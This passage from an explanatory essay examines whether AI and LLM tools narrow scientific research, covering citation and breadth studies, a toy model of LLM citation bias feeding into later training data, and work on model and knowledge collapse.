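The most quoted evidence of narrowing is about AI tools in general. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Compared with scientists who did not use AI, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

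To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding and compared how wide an area equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which may mean that many researchers were working separately on the same popular problem.

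The most common of these tools, such as support vector machines and neural networks for images, find patterns in data, and most of the tools do not write text. Hao and colleagues found that researchers use AI most where data are plentiful, which draws work towards those areas. This explanation doesn't apply to text generation, because an LLM doesn't need a large dataset to edit, for example, a paper on antenatal care. Hao and colleagues also found a similar pattern in papers published since ChatGPT's release, but they call that result preliminary.

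The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and a narrow batch of extra papers can still add something new. Hao and colleagues also couldn't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of which scientists adopt it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) treats the net effect on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous, since AI may make it easier to search close to existing work and harder to search far from it.

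The incentive might carry over to LLMs. An author who gets more papers and citations by using a tool has little reason to give it up, even if the field is becoming less varied. Kusumegi and colleagues' figures suggest that LLMs also increase authors' output.

### When papers become training data

Published papers become training data for later language models. If a model cites famous papers too often and researchers publish the references it generates, the next model will be trained on text that cites those papers even more often. A toy model shows how far this could go.

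Suppose famous papers receive 50% of the citations that people choose for themselves. An LLM doubles the odds that a citation goes to a famous paper, relative to the literature it learned from, and LLMs write half of all references. If famous papers have a share s of citations in one round, their share in the next is

next share = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2s/(1 + s).

People write half of the literature and models write the other half. The odds start at 1 to 1, or 50%. The first model doubles them to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the average across the two halves is 58%. The next model learns from that literature and doubles the odds again, producing 74% and raising the average to 62%. The average then rises to 63% and levels off at 64%, where the human half, still at 50%, offsets the models' doubling of the odds.

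The outcome depends heavily on what people do, as two variations show.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models write half, people choose independently | 50% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Models write half, people copy the current literature | 50% | 58% | 66% | 73% | 79% | 100% |
| Models write every reference | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 100% |

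When models write everything, the odds start at 1 to 1 and double each round without limit, reaching 16 to 1 after four rounds. They also keep growing, but more slowly, if people write half the references and take them from recent papers' reference lists. The share stays below 100% only because some authors find their sources in other ways, as the Kenyan team did by searching African Journals Online.

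In the first row, 8 of the 14 points come in round 1, before any model has learned from another model's references. Stopping developers from training on LLM-assisted papers would therefore prevent less than half of the rise.

The calculation also assumes that the same papers stay famous, although real fields move on, and that authors accept whatever the language model suggests. It assumes that each new language model is trained only on the latest round of papers, whereas real training data include older ones, which would slow the rise. The doubling of the odds is also invented. If language models instead halved the odds, the share would fall and settle at 36%.

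Research on training AI on AI-generated text covers a wider set of problems, including *model collapse*, the loss of variety in a model trained repeatedly on its own output. It resembles the effect in the third row, but it can occur without any preference for famous work, because each round of training loses some rare material. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) presents a training method that reduces this loss without needing to identify which documents AI wrote.

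*Knowledge collapse* is a progressive narrowing of what people know. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes the term from Peterson and links the narrowing to the growing use of AI in place of sources such as libraries. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models one way this could happen, in which experts learn from an archive that AI has diluted and then contribute weaker work to it. This is a harsher version of the case in the second row. However, the model produces different patterns of growth under different settings, so decline is only one possible outcome. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes related work in which people avoid the trap if they can override the AI and learn for themselves when copying fails. Independent searchers have the same role in the first row.

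Feedback can also occur without training a new model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) examines models that retrieve documents containing their own earlier answers. It points out that a person who asks ChatGPT for a list and then writes the article unaided also spreads the model's answer, and no AI detector would flag the article. Before LLMs, people who all relied on Google's top results created a similar loop, but each article cost more to produce.

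The evidence on whether real literatures are moving this way is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that models asked to fill in references on their own favour famous work. But in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, authors who adopted LLMs began to cite works that were 0.38 years younger and had 2.3% fewer citations than before, relative to authors who did not. The difference in citations is small enough that the works' age alone could explain it. After Bing added an AI chat feature, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing also opened more recent and less-cited papers than visitors from Google.

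The two findings probably describe different uses of LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues detected LLM help in papers' abstracts, so a model may only have edited the English while the author chose the references. They also counted only references they could confirm as real, as AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* reports, and did not assess whether those references were appropriate. Excluding unconfirmed references probably removes more obscure papers than famous ones, so it doesn't account for the result.

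There is no sign that LLM users doubled the odds of citing famous papers in 2023 and early 2024. Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more varied claims than older ones, which might weaken the preference for famous papers. But the citation data end in June 2024, before tools that search the literature and write a whole review came into wide use. The comparison needs repeating on papers from 2026, when a model is more likely to have supplied the references as well as the wording.
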